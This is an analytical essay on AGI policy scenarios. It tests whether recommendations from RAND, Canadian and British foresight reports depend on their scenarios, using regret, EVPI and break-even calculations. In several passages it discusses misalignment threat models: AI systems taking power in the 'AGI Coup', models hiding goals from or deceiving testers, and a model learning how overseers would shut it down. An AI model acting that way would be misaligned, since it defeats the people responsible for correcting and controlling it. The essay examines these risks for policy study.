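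In all four of Jackson's futures, AI brings large benefits, but the harm from accidents, misuse and social disruption varies. In the first and mildest, incidents are rare or small and the world gains a great deal overall. In the second, the harm is almost as large as the benefits. In the third, it is slightly larger than the benefits, and in the fourth it is far larger, though short of human extinction.

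Jackson then compares the winner of the race to advanced AI with a runner-up that gets the technology later but has 5 percent lower costs. If the annual benefit is B and the winner's annual cost is C, the winner gains B − C each year and the runner-up gains B − 0.95C. When AI is beneficial overall, a runner-up that starts h years late draws level after this many years, counted from the winner's start:

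Years to draw level = h × (B − 0.95C) / 0.05C

Jackson illustrates the two middle futures with graphs. The table below uses invented numbers for all four futures, with an annual benefit of 100 and a delay of two years.

| Future | Winner's annual cost | Winner's annual net | Runner-up's annual net | When the runner-up draws level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
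| Small net benefit | 95 | 5 | 9.75 | After about 4 years |
| Small net cost | 103 | −3 | 2.15 | Ahead from the start |
| Large net cost | 200 | −100 | −90 | Ahead from the start |

If AI's costs and benefits are nearly equal, a small advantage in resilience can decide the contest. If AI is mostly beneficial, that advantage hardly matters, and the early leader stays ahead for any practical period. Jackson recognizes that resilience matters more as accidents get worse, but the difference between 4 years and 162 is striking.

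In the two futures where AI does more harm than good, the runner-up leads from the start, mainly because it spent two years without AI. In the worst future, a country that never adopted AI would do even better, at least if other countries' accidents didn't affect it. Jackson expects accidents in that future to cross borders, in which case resilience would help even a country that uses little AI itself.

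The example also leaves out the cost of resilience, the runner-up. Suppose its protective measures cost 2 a year. They would save 1 in the mildest future, 4.75 and 5.15 in the middle two, and 10 in the worst, so the country would lose 1 a year in the mildest future and gain in the other three. With these numbers, resilience is a low-regret option and worth buying for anyone who takes the other three futures seriously. It would be no-regret only if it cost no more than it saved in the mildest future. That is probably true of spending limits on AI agents and less likely for a complete manual backup of the power grid.

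A more serious limitation is that the winner in the example cannot use its lead to stop anyone else. If AGI gave its first owner the "wonder weapon" that Mitre describes, the runner-up might never benefit from its lower costs. Jackson also sets aside futures in which AI destroys humanity. The comparison therefore tests resilience well across different levels of accidents, but it omits the most extreme rivalry and misalignment scenarios, where security officials disagree most.

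Jackson also argues that most resilience measures work even if no one knows who or what caused an incident, and this argument holds up better in those scenarios. A hospital with a working backup system does not have to wait to find out, unlike the players deciding how to treat China in Robot Insurgency.

### Why the reports agree

The recommendations might recur because they are robust. This explanation is probably right for some narrow measures, such as the backup systems and stronger biosecurity that both RAND's players and Jackson favor. Their value depends little on how AI develops, and the same is true of a government's ability to reach the right people in an emergency.

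Vague wording also explains some of the agreement. The RAND newsletter *AI could determine national fates and reshuffle the deck of global power* lists steps that Mazarr thinks would make societies more competitive, including building AI skills in government, improving the information environment and cutting bureaucracy. Hardly anyone opposes a more skilled government or a better information environment, but people would disagree about which laws should improve the information and who should enforce them.

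The same thing happens in grand strategy. Yuan (2026) introduces a Chinese translation of the RAND paper *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates* and praises its finding that the United States and China both want to remain able to decide their own futures. It is encouraging that a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai and a group at RAND agree on this. But an American who wants to race and a Chinese official who wants to catch up could both accept the finding and still see the other's program as the main threat to that ability.

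Authors agree less about large, specific proposals than about sensible preparations. A US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project" for AGI, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Panelists at the Federation of American Scientists forum thought such a project would be infeasible and might do harm, since private companies lead the field and much of the research is open. Sullivan and Feldman think Washington might have to consider one if superintelligence is possible and hard to copy and China is making an all-out effort to build it, but probably not if China isn't racing.

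A proposal can be more specific and still aim for low regret. Noahpinion's blog post *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* is about preparing the United States to slow down the automation of AI research if it becomes too dangerous. The post says it is unclear whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks, and it raises the concern that the government would do it badly. It therefore sets five criteria for any measure, one of which is that the measure must affect only development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm. A critic can argue that a particular measure fails this test, which isn't possible with a recommendation as vague as "improve preparedness."

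The authors also know one another's work and often know each other personally. Six of the eight reports in the table come wholly or partly from RAND. Predd co-wrote the paper behind Mitre's testimony, led *Finding Common Ground* and co-wrote the report on the Two Moonshots exercise. Jackson takes the idea of five AI races from earlier work by Mitre, Predd and a third author. He had also written about AI accidents with Frelinger. Negele and colleagues cite Predd when they ask what Europe should do if AGI arrives very quickly. RAND experts also took part in the Federation of American Scientists forum. The forum's partner and funder was the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extreme risks from AI.

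An official who counts eight reports as eight independent opinions will overestimate the evidence, though the connections between their writers do not make the advice wrong. Specialists in a small field are bound to meet, and they do not simply repeat each other. Jackson, for example, complains that other writers on AI strategy have neglected resilience as a source of national advantage. The overlap with Sullivan and Feldman is smaller but more informative, because they come from outside this circle. They share the concern for allies and risk management, but put computing power, robotics and manufacturing at the top of their list.

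Of the three explanations, vague wording seems to account for most of the agreement, because the same authors disagree once a proposal costs money or meets opposition. Shared authorship helps to explain why the lists are similar in form and emphasis. Fewer recommendations are truly robust than the reports suggest, and those are mostly backups, disease surveillance, emergency contacts and people who understand the technology.

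### From recommendation to law

By late 2026, governments had adopted several of these ideas, especially those about testing and reporting. Jackson quotes the US AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promised to keep the government "at the forefront of evaluating national security risks in frontier models." Jackson finds similar language in China's latest five-year plan, which discusses a system for managing AI risks, and in a separate Chinese policy on the use of AI, which calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Both countries could adopt these measures without competing any less.

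A US executive order of June 2026 went further by calling for a voluntary arrangement under which the government can examine the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that one exists in practice. OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and in June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw two models. A testing program that can delay a product costs a company far more than one that only produces reports, so a measure that looked like harmless preparation can become contentious once officials act on the results.

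Outsiders have little way to judge whether the arrangement has made anyone safer. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of a model's dangerous abilities could help criminals. But the public cannot tell a good testing program from a formality without at least knowing how many models officials examined and how many problems they found.

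State laws on incident reporting are easier to assess because they set deadlines, and a company either reports on time or does not. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that California has required large AI developers since January 2026 to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. Starting January 1, 2027, New York will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to report incidents within 72 hours, and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation.

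Their effect on safety will be harder to measure, because if the number of reports rises, accidents may have become more common or companies may have become more honest. An independent check would help tell which. Illinois has passed the first state law requiring annual outside audits of the largest developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), but the audits do not start until 2028.

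## Do the recommendations depend on the scenarios?

Writers on AGI imagine very different futures but recommend much the same preparations. The preparations may be robust, or the writers may have given advice they would have given without any scenarios. Readers can partly tell which by checking which of a report's recommendations would change if one of its scenarios were removed.

### A test that readers can repeat

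The test has three steps and requires only the report itself.

1. List each recommended action, in words specific enough that an outsider could tell whether a government had done it.
2. For each scenario, mark whether the report's own reasoning supports the action, is neutral or counts against it. Write "mixed" if the reasoning points both ways or if the answer depends on how officials carry out the action.
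3. Delete each scenario in turn and ask which actions would leave the list, join it or need a different form.

The marks should follow the report's reasoning, because a reader who marks by personal opinion only learns whether they agree with the report. An action supported in every column does not depend on the scenarios. A hedge typically has support in one column and neutral marks elsewhere. If an action has support in some columns and marks against it in others, officials need a view on which future is more likely before they adopt it. Neutral marks need some care, because reports rarely count costs, and an expensive measure that achieves nothing in a scenario is a loss there.

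In the illustrative payoff table used earlier, removing one scenario can change which option has the highest expected value. If all three scenarios are equally likely, Resilience ranks first, at 5.67. Without the misalignment scenario, Accelerate ranks first, at 8 compared with 6 for Resilience. Removing just the plateau scenario or just the rivalry scenario leaves Resilience tied with Slow and coordinate, at 5.5.

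### The value of knowing which future will arrive

Decision theorists have a measure of how much a choice depends on the scenarios, called the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). It is the most that a planner should give up to learn, before choosing, which scenario will occur. With E for the probability-weighted average across scenarios:

EVPI = E[max over a of u(a, s)] − max over a of E[u(a, s)]

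The first term is the average score for a planner who always learns the scenario in advance and picks the best option for it. The second is the best average score for a planner who must choose without knowing the scenario. In the illustrative table, the best scores in the three scenarios are 8, 9 and 8, which average 8.33. Resilience, the best choice without the information, averages 5.67, so the information is worth 2.67 points. Real forecasts are worth less because they are less reliable.

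Resilience's average regret is also 2.67, because EVPI always equals the lowest average regret among the options. EVPI is therefore zero if one option is best in every scenario.

The EVPI can be positive even when there is a no-regret option. The cheaper version of Resilience, which scores 8 in the plateau scenario, is no-regret. Perfect information would still be worth 2 points, because a planner who knew rivalry was coming would do better to accelerate.

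The calculation changes if measures do not compete and a government only has to decide whether to fund a single one. With its original scores, Resilience is 2 points worse than waiting in the plateau and 4 points better in each of the other scenarios, an average gain of 2. A planner who could foresee a plateau would skip the measure in that case and gain 2.67 on average, so that foresight is worth 0.67. It would be worth nothing for a measure that never did worse than waiting, since the planner would fund it anyway. In the readers' test, such a measure would have a row with no marks against it, provided the marks include costs.

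### Centralization in RAND's eight scenarios

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) describes eight geopolitical futures, one for each combination of two levels of centralization and four outcomes. The RAND team drew on published research and 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and chose the futures for the size of their effects rather than their probability.

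| | AGI empowers the US | AGI empowers US adversaries | AGI weakens both | AGI development stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers in a close race | 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | 2. Cold War 2 | 3. The Wild Frontier | 4. The Corked Bottle |
| One developer leads | 5. The New '90s | 6. Authoritarian Advantage | 7. The AGI Coup | 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Pavel and colleagues call the centralization of AGI development perhaps the most crucial factor. If AGI requires enormous computing power, only a few companies and states can build it, and the leader may gain a large advantage. If training becomes cheap, or if somebody releases or steals a powerful model, many groups will have AGI and governments will struggle to control any of them. Policy can increase or decrease centralization. Export controls on advanced chips, for instance, can reduce the number of places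 with enough computing power to develop AGI.

But all four outcomes appear in both rows of the grid, so the outcome depends on more than how centralized development is. When several developers race, the United States comes out ahead if defenses keep pace with attacks and its allies help keep chips from rivals. It ends up in a standoff with China if AGI stays expensive and chip restrictions fail. States lose power to companies, criminals and radicals if AGI is cheap, and development nearly halts if an accident frightens governments into a treaty early enough.

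When one developer leads, the United States dominates if it can do almost everything itself and make AGI reliable. China dominates if AGI suits authoritarian government, for example by giving a ruler honest advice that frightened subordinates would not. AI systems take power if companies deploy them too hastily to keep control. War may come if China believes it is about to fall behind permanently. Whether people can control AGI and whether it favors attackers seem to matter at least as much as centralization. Pavel and colleagues acknowledge that geopolitical decisions also affect how centralized development becomes.

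### Three implications tested against eight futures

Pavel and colleagues write that they do "not offer specific policy recommendations", but their conclusion includes three implications for policymakers. They say the United States should invest in its leadership in AI research, development and talent, build resilient alliances around shared principles for governing AGI, and develop strong safety and alignment protocols. The table marks each according to the reasoning in the scenarios. It also includes export controls on chips, which they discuss but don't list among the three.

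| Scenario | US leadership | Alliances | Safety protocols | Chip controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Coalition of Democracies | Supports | Supports | Supports | Supports |
| 2. Cold War 2 | Mixed | Neutral | Supports | Neutral |
| 3. The Wild Frontier | Neutral | Neutral | Supports | Neutral |
| 4. The Corked Bottle | Against | Neutral | Supports | Neutral |
| 5. The New '90s | Supports | Neutral | Supports | Supports |
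| 6. Authoritarian Advantage | Neutral | Supports | Neutral | Neutral |
| 7. The AGI Coup | Against | Neutral | Supports | Neutral |
| 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing | Against | Mixed | Neutral | Against |

Pavel and colleagues justify investment in US leadership by its role in "multiple favorable scenarios." The two scenarios that clearly support it are the Coalition of Democracies and the New '90s. Both are favorable by definition, because they fill the column in which AGI empowers the United States. The team also lists continued American leadership as its first assumption for the Coalition. It is therefore nearly circular to justify leadership by its value in futures where the United States leads and benefits from doing so.

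The less favorable scenarios raise serious objections to the advice to lead. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, a growing American lead and a shortage of chips convince China that it must act before it is too late, perhaps by threatening Taiwan. Pavel and colleagues compare this with Japan's position before Pearl Harbor. In the Corked Bottle, fear of falling behind leads both powers to evade the treaty that restrains them. In the AGI Coup, companies and states that race ahead leave cautious competitors behind and then lose control of their systems. Pavel and colleagues warn about conflict with China elsewhere in their conclusion but do not connect the warning to their advice to lead.

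Some of these marks are disputable. Authoritarian Advantage has a neutral mark for leadership because the United States in that scenario suffers mainly from unemployment, disinformation and unrest, which more AI research would not obviously solve. A reader who thinks a stronger American industry would have limited China's influence could mark it as support. Leadership would then have three scenarios in its favor and three against.

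The case for alliances is narrower than Pavel and colleagues suggest. They call alliances crucial in scenarios that protect US interests. This is true of the Coalition, because the United States cannot control the supply of chips alone. But in the New '90s, the best scenario for the United States, they assume that the country depends far less on others. Authoritarian Advantage, a bad outcome for the United States, supports the case better, since US protectionism strains relations with allies that trade with China and the country loses influence abroad. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, whether an alliance helps depends on what it does, because a joint effort to deny China chips might provoke it, while shared principles hardly would.

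Safety protocols come closest to being useful in every scenario, and the team's claim that they "may be necessary" whatever happens is suitably cautious. The protocols would probably achieve less in the Wild Frontier, where reckless developers ignore them. They also do little about a dictator whose AI works exactly as intended, or about a war that starts because one government overestimates what another's AI can do.

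Deleting any single scenario would leave all three implications on the list. The Coalition scenario supports all three by itself, and Pavel and colleagues say many policymakers and technologists hope for it. A team that had written only this scenario could have reached the same advice. The other seven add some support for alliances and a good deal for safety, but they add more objections to leadership than support for it.

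The assessment of chip controls depends much more on a particular scenario. If Mushroom Cloud Computing were left out, no scenario would count against them, and someone who ignored their cost could call them no-regret. Other specific advice is also tied to one scenario. Under Cold War 2, the team suggests more transparency about AGI development and unofficial talks between American and Chinese experts (Track Two diplomacy). Neither idea is among the three implications, although both address a danger that a larger American lead could make worse.

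### Results for the Canadian set and the exercises

The six recommendations of Cass-Beggs and da Mota depend on their scenarios more than RAND's three implications do. Without Rogue ASI, the proposal to prevent AGI and superintelligence would lose its main support, and the only remaining advice on pausing would be to have the ability to pause. Without Hypercompetition, there would be much less reason for arms control, including the suggestion that governments consider protocols for predictable sabotage and retaliation. Without AI Stall, only one scenario would come with advice to adopt AI, and that advice includes a warning against adopting too much.

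One Canadian recommendation combines measures that depend on the scenarios to very different degrees. Cass-Beggs and da Mota want governments to identify areas where AI may need limits, such as nuclear missile launches, critical infrastructure and personal companionship. They also mention limits on the share of tasks that people automate. If progress stalled, keeping AI out of launch decisions would sacrifice little, but a general limit on automation could prevent much of the growth that a country would otherwise enjoy.

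In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, players wanted to harden networks whoever the attacker was, but the best policy toward China reversed depending on who was responsible. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues observed players who all had the same scenario but gave different advice depending on their beliefs about the advantage of reaching AGI first. Deleting scenarios cannot detect this kind of dependence, so to test the advice, a reader would have to treat each belief as a separate scenario.

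### Did the advice come before the scenarios?

A skeptic could argue that RAND's team had already chosen its advice and added the eight scenarios as illustration, and some of the timing is consistent with that. Two years before the scenarios appeared, an overlapping team had already written in *AI and Geopolitics* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2023) that governments would need new regulatory frameworks whether or not AI threatened humanity's existence. The experts RAND interviewed commented on earlier drafts of the scenarios, with names such as the New Renaissance, and the team developed the final eight afterward. Several of those experts recommended partnerships between governments and AI companies, but they could not have based that advice on the finished scenarios.

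This evidence is fairly weak. People can hold an opinion in 2023, test it honestly in 2025 and still believe it. Regulatory frameworks are also a different proposal from alignment protocols. Pavel and colleagues mainly wanted to broaden policymakers' thinking, and they gave the three implications only a short paragraph.

The choice of scenarios can favor a conclusion even when nobody intends it. For CFG's *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, the team started with 25 factors, reduced them to nine yes-or-no questions and considered the 512 possible combinations of answers. CFG then left out futures in which powerful open-weight models exist without large-scale misuse. It did so because it thought misuse mattered more for policy and wanted to keep the set small, not because it considered these futures unlikely. A reader who used this set to test restrictions on open-weight models would therefore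 have trouble finding a scenario that counts against them, because the set omits the future that best supports the opposing side, in which such models are common and mostly harmless.

### Judgment, assumptions and the search for failures

Defenders of scenarios can reply that scenarios have uses besides deriving recommendations. Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI* (2026) presents its four scenarios as a way to question assumptions, not as predictions. Pavel and colleagues quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning, in the foreword to a book about Pearl Harbor, that planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable." An official who has considered how American success might provoke China may recognize the danger sooner, even if the exercise changed no recommendation. EVPI does not measure this benefit because it takes the options and their scores as given, whereas practice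 with unfamiliar futures may help people think of better options or correct the scores.

Scenarios can also expose assumptions that a plain list of recommendations would hide, and RAND's study does this well. It drew on assumption-based planning, an older RAND method in which planners identify a plan's assumptions and watch for signs that they are no longer true. For the Coalition scenario, Pavel and colleagues say it is unclear whether a technical lead in AI would give the United States a geopolitical advantage, since a country that follows quickly might gain most of the same benefits. If it did, investing in leadership would be worth much less, even in the scenarios that support it. CFG's draft assumed that an arms race would end in acute conflict. Outside experts suggested that the rivals might instead settle into a long standoff, and CFG wrote both endings.

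A search for robust options should produce advice that stays the same across scenarios, and this is the best reply to the skeptic. But a real search also finds options that fail. In their study of growth and pollution, Lempert and colleagues first reported that all 16 of their fixed strategies failed in some scenario, then described an adaptive strategy that did better. Neither RAND's eight-scenario study nor the Canadian report has a comparable list of measures that looked promising until a scenario counted against them. Such a list might take only a page, and it would be much better evidence of robustness than another scenario that supports the same advice.

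### The British attempt to test policies

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) designed a set of scenarios specifically for testing policies. It developed these *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) in 2023 for the AI Safety Summit that November. Its team defined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties, which made 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible ones, leaving 13, and experts voted for the final five.

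GO-Science wrote its scenarios "policy off", meaning that they contain no new action by the British government. A department can therefore add its own policy to a scenario and consider what would change. This is harder with RAND's Coalition scenario, which already includes allied restrictions on chips and assumes that they work, so a reader cannot use it to find out whether such restrictions would work.

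GO-Science separated its findings into "low regret" areas and trade-offs. The low-regret areas were reducing bias in AI models, helping people to use AI safely and working more closely with other countries. The trade-offs were how openly developers should share powerful models, how fast development should go and who should benefit. This is more useful than a single list because ministers can see where they still have to choose. But GO-Science had deliberately left out any largely favorable future, which is where unnecessary precautions would cause the most regret. One scenario, AI Disappoints, has slow progress and comes fairly close to such a future.

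The update, GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), added a more favorable future called Augmented Growth, in which the economy booms, AI systems are mostly secure and people keep a role in most tasks. Training people to use AI looks like a good investment there. It looks less promising in the update's Transformation Economy scenario, where companies automate most work that people can do remotely and only about half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Training might still prevent accidents, so it could remain low-regret, but the case for it would be more limited than the 2023 findings suggested.

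It is difficult to keep government policy out of a scenario, even for a team that has made it a rule. In Augmented Growth, the EU and the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, which includes Britain, have agreed on international safety standards. A British official could not easily use that scenario to ask what would happen if Britain refused to join.

### Evidence that scenarios change decisions

Organizations that produce scenarios more often report how widely officials use them than what officials do differently afterward. GO-Science reports that departments across the British government have used its 2023 set to stress-test policies, and that the scenarios are in regular demand. Its foreword and executive summary name no policy that a department changed or abandoned as a result. Shamir and colleagues persuaded senior officials in three European countries to play cabinet members for a session.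 Both examples suggest that officials are interested, and busy officials probably would not keep asking for scenarios if they learned nothing from them. But neither example shows that a government made a different decision because of the scenarios.

Canada is a more suggestive case. Its government co-hosted the Ottawa workshop in 2025, and its national security strategy of October 2026 commits the country to preparing for worst cases, as the workshop had urged. But governments have many other reasons to make this commitment, including wars and pandemics, so the workshop may have had little influence.

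There is better evidence that scenarios can change advice during an exercise. Players in all four runs of Robot Insurgency reconsidered their earlier recommendations after learning that a rogue AI was responsible. But they were advising a fictional president and did not have to cancel a program or take money from a colleague's budget.

A ministry could test whether a scenario workshop changes its plans by having several policy teams write down their plans and spending priorities, sending half the teams to the workshop, and comparing all the plans six months later. If the teams that attended changed their plans no more than the others did, the workshop would have had almost no value for those decisions, although it might still have improved the officials' judgment in a later crisis. Because a changed plan might be worse than the original, the teams should record which scenario caused each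 change and why, so that someone who disagrees can check the reasoning.

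## Measures that help against rivals but harm if AI is misaligned

Some measures have strong support in one scenario and strong objections in another, and the most consequential ones concern the race for AGI itself. A government that speeds up its AI program may stay ahead of a hostile state, which helps if that state is the main danger. But if nobody can control the resulting system, speeding up only brings the disaster closer. Better management does not fix this, because a program that efficiently builds an uncontrollable AGI does more harm than one that wastes its budget and fails.

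### The break-even probability

Suppose a measure brings a benefit b under rivalry and does harm h under misalignment, compared with what the government would otherwise have done. If p is the probability of misalignment and no other future is possible, the measure is worth taking on average when:

(1 − p) × b > p × h, which means p < b / (b + h)

With b = 3 and h = 9, the limit is 25 percent, so an official should take the measure if they put the probability of misalignment at 20 percent, but not if they put it at 30 percent. Adding a scenario in which AI progress stalls and the measure makes no difference does not change the limit, but p then means the probability of misalignment given that progress does not stall.

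The limit, like regret, depends on which alternatives the planner considers. In the illustrative payoff table, Accelerate scores 9 under rivalry and 0 under misalignment, while Waiting scores 2 and 1. Compared with waiting, accelerating gains 7 under rivalry (b) and loses 1 under misalignment (h), so it is better unless the probability of misalignment exceeds 87.5 percent. Slow and coordinate scores 3 and 8. Compared with that option, b is 6 and h is 8, and the limit drops to 43 percent.

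A measure may also change the probability of misalignment. Suppose a crash program with b = 3 and h = 9 raises it from 15 to 20 percent. Both figures are below the limit of 25 percent, so the program passes the simple rule. At 20 percent, its expected gain is 0.6 points. But the program has also made misalignment 5 percentage points more likely. If misalignment would be 20 points worse than rivalry even without the program, this increase lowers the expected outcome by 1 point, and the program loses 0.4 points on average.

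Competition seems to affect how carefully companies work. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, points out in the collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all had policies that let them relax their safeguards if others did so. He also notes that companies that had sometimes held a model back for many months were giving outside testers only days or weeks, though he grants that better testing procedures explain part of the change. Tan's *The Suicide Region* builds this effect into a mathematical model of the race, in which the risk of catastrophe depends on the players' own choices. Standard investment theory predicts that a player facing such uncertainty will wait. Tan's model is meant to explain why the United States and China are speeding up instead, although both acknowledge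 that AGI could cause a global catastrophe.

### Faster development

In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps makes an argument for speed that, unusually, does not depend on winning. She thinks the most dangerous time is the long approach to AGI, when governments cannot tell what their rivals have or intend. The United States and the Soviet Union went through a similar period from 1945 to 1962, with crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If countries moved through the approach to AGI quickly and openly, they would have less time to misjudge each other. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would interpret a sanction or a blockade.

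The argument depends on openness as much as speed. Kreps assumes that governments can see test results and the scale of each other's training runs, but a race gives them reasons to hide both. Kreps also expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, so development that is fast by that standard could still be slower than many forecasts published in 2026. The argument considers AI that makes mistakes but not AI that deceives its users. If a misaligned system advised leaders in a nuclear crisis, its skill at predicting their reactions would add to the danger.

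How much a country gains by being first to build AGI depends partly on nuclear weapons. In another paper in the collection, Fearon argues that AGI is unlikely to let any country safely invade a nuclear-armed state, because a disarming first strike would require an enormous number of things to go right on the first attempt, with no realistic test beforehand. The defender could disconnect its command systems from outside networks, use decoys, or smuggle small warheads into the attacker's country. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes the opposite view, noting that military planners have long considered strikes meant to cripple a rival's nuclear forces.

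If Fearon is right and the benefit of speed is 1 instead of 3, the break-even probability falls from 25 to 10 percent. An article in Lawfare raises a related objection, that competition in AI has no finish line, so a country that sprints to one milestone may gain only a temporary advantage. However, leaders act on what they believe, and Mueller, writing in the same collection as Fearon, warns that a government might attack a rival's AI program because it fears a disarming strike that was never technically possible.

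### Using a lead to buy time for safety

Some people want to race because they worry about misalignment. The essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote in 2024 that an international treaty on safety "seems fanciful." If rivals will not slow down together, a careful country can slow down only when it is ahead. A one-year lead would give it up to a year to test and correct a dangerous system before anyone else had one. If the leader uses its time that way, racing helps whether the threat is a rival or misaligned AI.

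This works only if the leader knows roughly how far ahead it is and its lead survives espionage. The rival must not respond by cutting its own safety work or attacking. Researchers must be able to use the extra months to build a safer system, which may be impossible if the problem requires decades. The leader must also stop when it gets bad news, even after years of telling its staff and voters that speed is essential.

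The shrinking time for outside tests is some evidence that companies use their leads to release earlier. A national lead may not help much either if several companies share it. Suppose the best American company is a year ahead of China but only a month ahead of another American company. It could pause for a month without falling behind. To use the rest of its lead over China, it would need an agreement with its domestic competitor or a government order.

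Racing also shortens the time for safety research before the lead begins. For example, AGI might arrive in 60 months without a race, or in 36 months with a race that gives the winner a 12-month lead. The race would then leave safety researchers 48 months instead of 60. It would still be better for safety if a month of research on a nearly finished AGI is worth more than two earlier months. That is plausible because researchers could study the actual system, but less plausible if the system can hide its goals from them. A government could avoid most of this trade-off by lengthening its lead in ways that do not bring AGI closer, such as preventing theft.

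### A national AGI project

A government could also bring AGI development into one national project, as a US congressional commission has recommended. Against rivals, such a project could pool computing power and keep out spies. If AI is misaligned, the project's managers could pause without anyone in the same country overtaking them, which is an important advantage over having several competing companies. A central project could therefore be the best place to use a lead for safety.

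In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang oppose an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence. They expect rivals to see the project as a bid for domination and try to stop it. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman reached a similar conclusion using game theory, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*. They found that a race to superintelligence would increase the risks of great-power war and loss of control, and would undermine liberal democracy.

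The risk to democracy exists even if the AI is perfectly obedient. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson and two colleagues that the head of an AI project, or a head of state, could create an AI workforce loyal to one person and use it to seize power. The Canadian workshop report faces the same difficulty, since it recommends state control in one scenario and warns of capture of the state in another.

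Secrecy and centralization need separate scores because a government can have either without the other. If AI is misaligned, centralization may help, provided someone in the project has the authority and the desire to stop work. Secrecy is harder to defend in that scenario because outside scientists could not check the project's safety claims. Employees who saw a model deceive its testers also could not warn other laboratories, so a rival might repeat the same mistake. A government could keep the model's design secret and still publish its safety failures, although some of those reports would reveal something about the design.

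### Classified data and rapid military adoption

Players in RAND's Two Moonshots exercise looked for ways to give AI companies classified data. A model trained on intelligence reports and weapons tests could be much more useful to the armed forces. But if the model is misaligned, it may have learned from that data how the people who need to shut it down defend themselves. Anyone who stole a copy of the model might also be able to extract secrets from it, so the measure is risky even in a contest between states.

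The risk depends heavily on whether the company trains its main model on the data or the government runs a separate copy on its own network. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, discuss an American plan to use commercial models, including Grok, on both classified and unclassified networks. A separate copy need not send anything back to the company or pass on what it learns to the public version. It would still be close to sensitive decisions, so officials would need to limit what it can do as well as what it can read.

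The clearest official argument for taking this kind of risk comes from the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth sent the department's senior leaders an artificial intelligence strategy (Department of War, 2026) that aims to speed up American "Military AI Dominance." Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* quotes his judgment that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

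Hegseth is making a break-even claim without giving the numbers. He may be right if "imperfect alignment" means software that sometimes misreads a supply request. The claim would need far more evidence if it covered a system that might deceive its commanders, because h would be much larger. Testing is one of the main ways to learn which kind of imperfection a system has, but Hegseth also described testing and evaluation as one of the barriers that the department was "blowing up," according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

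Supporters of rapid adoption can reply that soldiers discover faults by using a system, and that a military which waits for perfect software will lose to one that doesn't. This is convincing for tools whose mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse. But learning through use also requires someone to record the mistakes and withdraw systems that make too many. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the Pentagon for instead measuring success by how fast it adopts new technology.

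Fast adoption can do harm even when every system obeys its operators. Brundage describes a "flash war", modeled on the stock market's flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems on two sides react to each other and escalate before any human understands what is happening. Counting only the military advantage as b therefore overstates it, because b should also account for the chance of an accidental war.

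### Export controls on chips

Export controls are less clearly harmful than the other measures if AI is misaligned. Restrictions on advanced chips slow a rival country's AI program. They may still help under misalignment, because fewer developers can build a dangerous system and the leader may have more time to work on safety. Hendrycks and colleagues include export controls in their plan to keep powerful AI from spreading, especially to terrorists.

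The harm from chip restrictions comes from how the other side responds. RAND's Mushroom Cloud Computing scenario includes the worst response, a war over a shortage of chips. A milder response is for China to build a separate chip industry, which Brundage warns would make it harder for inspectors to track computing power and reduce both countries' incentive to negotiate. Restrictions that slow China's progress toward AGI could therefore later prevent the United States from checking whether China was keeping an agreement to slow down.

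Brundage suggests selling the best chips to companies and countries that accept safety standards and audits, and cutting off their access if inspectors confirm a violation. The seller might also be able to turn the chips off remotely. Conditional access gives buyers a reason to cooperate, which a complete ban does not. But few governments would want to depend on hardware that a rival could disable, so the seller would need to limit when it could do so.

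### Threats to sabotage a rival's project

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter a race by threatening to sabotage any project that tries to reach superintelligence alone. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a name modeled on mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. A state might begin with covert interference or a cyberattack on a training run and, if that failed, destroy data centers. If each side expected such sabotage, neither would start a program the other could not tolerate.

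MAIM could be useful whether or not AI is aligned, because it would slow the whole race. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a country racing ahead tries to slow its adversary, whereas mutual deterrence slows both countries. The extra months would help safety researchers in both countries. But MAIM also carries a risk of war in either case.

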